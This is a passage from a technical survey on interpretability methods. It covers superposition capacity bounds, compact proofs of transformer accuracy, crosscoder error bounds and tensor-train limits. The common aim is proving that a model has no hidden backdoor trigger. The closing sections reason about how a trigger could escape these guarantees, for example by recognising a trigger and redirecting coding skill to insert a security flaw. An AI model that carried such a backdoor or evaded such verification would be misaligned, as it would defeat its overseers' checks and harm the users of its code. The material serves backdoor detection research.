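*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) gives a limit in the other direction, on how many features a network of a given size can compute. Suppose a fixed architecture must be able to compute any ordered list of $m'$ pairwise ANDs, depending on its weights. The same ANDs can appear in $m'!$ orders, and each order needs a different setting of the weights, so the weights need at least $\log_2(m'!)$ bits. For a million ANDs, this is 18.5 million bits, so a square matrix of 16-bit weights must be at least 1,075 neurons wide to hold them. In general, $n$ neurons can compute at most on the order of $n^2/\log n$ such features,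 even if the network makes some errors.

Adler and Shavit also construct networks that come close to this limit, using on the order of $\sqrt{m'}\log m'$ neurons. Each stage ends with a threshold that restores exact values, so errors don't build up between stages. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) gives this step as the reason these networks have a higher capacity than Hänni and colleagues' circuits.

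Applied to all of GPT-3's 175 billion parameters at 16 bits each, the counting argument allows about 80 billion features. Researchers identified about 12 million interpretable features in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and thought the full set was probably orders of magnitude larger. The limit applies only to an architecture that must handle every list of features. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, it doesn't restrict a network built for one particular list, which may need far fewer parameters. The limit therefore can't show that a given model can't compute another feature.

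Researchers disagree about how much trained networks compute in superposition. According to the survey, Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to apply ReLU to 100 features, and it did better than a network that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest. Bhagat and colleagues then showed that the set-up had also mixed the features together in the target, and that the advantage disappeared without this mixing. In later experiments by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, a network trained on squared error handled only half the features. When the training penalised large errors more heavily, the network spread each feature over five to seven shared neurons. Finding a computed feature in a network's activity is weak evidence that the network uses it, because Hänni and colleagues proved that even random layers make all pairwise ANDs readable.

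### Proofs of a particular model's performance

All the limits so far depend only on a model's design or size. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) instead uses explanations of particular trained models to prove how accurate those models are. A good explanation can make the proof much shorter than checking every input.

The models were 151 small transformers, each with one layer and one attention head, trained to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. They attend most to the largest number and copy it to the output. There are $64^4$ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, which is few enough to check them all.

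| Proof | Proved accuracy | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 99.92% | about 140 trillion |
| Split the model into its main paths | 95.31% | about 34 million |
| Use more of the explanation | 70.2% | about 2 million |

The proved accuracy falls although the models stay the same, because a proof must hold even if whatever the explanation leaves out takes the worst possible values. Small errors then add up quickly. If 100 unrelated errors of size 0.01 have random signs, their sum is typically about 0.1, but a proof that uses no information about the signs has to allow for 1. Gross and colleagues call these "compounding structureless errors" and consider them a key obstacle to short proofs.

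The obstacle remains even when the remainder looks negligible by its entanglement entropy. The matrix that determines how much one number attends to another has a largest singular value of about 7,800 and a second largest of about 13, so the largest term has over 99.99% of the squared weight and the entropy is close to zero. Yet a proof that used only singular values to bound the remainder of this matrix guaranteed an accuracy of just 28.4%, while a more careful treatment guaranteed 67.5%. Using the same shortcut on the direct path from the last number to the output lowered the guaranteed accuracy from 63.3% to about 0.0003%.

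An accuracy guarantee also leaves room for triggers, because at 95.31% about 787,000 inputs could still have wrong answers. But the method works for any score, including one that is 1 for an acceptable output and 0 for a forbidden one. A proof that this score averages above $1-1/64^4$ would mean that no input could produce a forbidden output. This would rule out a particular behaviour, not just limit an amount of computation. Among the proofs in the table, only the complete check is precise enough to do this.

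*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses network verification software to find a small part of a network that provably agrees with the whole network throughout a continuous region of inputs. The guarantee covers even rare inputs in that region that testing would miss, but a trigger outside the region could still work.

### The error of sparse decompositions

Writing a proof by hand for each model isn't practical at scale. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to derive one from a crosscoder, which is a sparse autoencoder trained on many layers at once. It describes the activity in all these layers with a single list of features. If $\varepsilon_l$ is the error of this description after layer $l$, then

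$$\varepsilon_l\le K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1}+\delta_l ,$$

where $K_l$ is the most that the layer can amplify a difference and $\delta_l$ is the new error that it adds. Part of $\delta_l$ comes from interactions, because several features can feed the same neuron and the description treats them separately.

For a language model with 33 million parameters trained on children's stories, the bounds were informative for a single feed-forward layer but not for the whole model. The researchers also measured the model's performance after replacing its activity with the crosscoder's reconstruction. On their scale, 1 means no loss of performance and 0 means a loss as large as that from deleting the features. The score was above 0.9 in the first layer and 0.13 in the last. The crosscoder had only 1,536 features, twice the model's width, so larger ones may do better.

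An extra penalty during training reduced the interactions and raised the strongest feature's average share of a neuron's input from 30% to 60%, with almost no increase in reconstruction error. The paper also reports preliminary evidence of significant interactions in sleeper agents, which are models with a planted trigger. These interactions could help detect such models, but the scores are averages over 10,000 tokens, so they don't bound what happens on a rare input.

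### Combining these limits with bond dimension

Compact proofs would benefit most from a bound on bond dimension, because it would let them compute sums exactly instead of assuming the worst case. If two parts of the remainder are $r$ and $-r$, a proof that bounds them separately has to allow for an error of $2|r|$. If both are tensor trains, adding them by placing them side by side and then summing over all inputs gives exactly zero.

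Together, the two methods could even rule out a particular output. Suppose a compact proof shows that, on every input, the explanation scores some permitted token at least 1 higher than a forbidden token. Suppose also that the residual is a tensor train whose squared values, summed over all inputs and output tokens, total less than $\tfrac14$. The residual can then change the difference between two scores by at most $\sqrt2\times\tfrac12\approx0.71$, so the forbidden token never has the highest score, and the analyst doesn't need to search for triggers. Softmax prevents this in a standard transformer, so the analyst would need either a tensor-based network or an approximation with a proved error bound on every input. The limit of $\tfrac14$ is also very strict, because the sum covers every possible input.

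Combining a cap on bond dimension with caps on depth, storage and feature count helps less. Caps on rank and depth would together exclude both the comparison of long strings and the million-step hash. But a test for one 40-bit string has rank 1 and depth 6, takes about 40 bits to store and adds one feature, so it fits under any realistic combination of these caps.

The caps could still restrict what a trigger sets off. A small enough limit on the residual's storage would exclude a long memorised message, and a limit on depth would exclude a long calculation that leaves no trace in the text. But a harmful response may not need a long message or a long calculation. For example, if a trigger makes a coding model insert a security flaw, the model can use the programming skill that the analyst has already explained, so the residual only has to recognise the trigger and redirect that skill.
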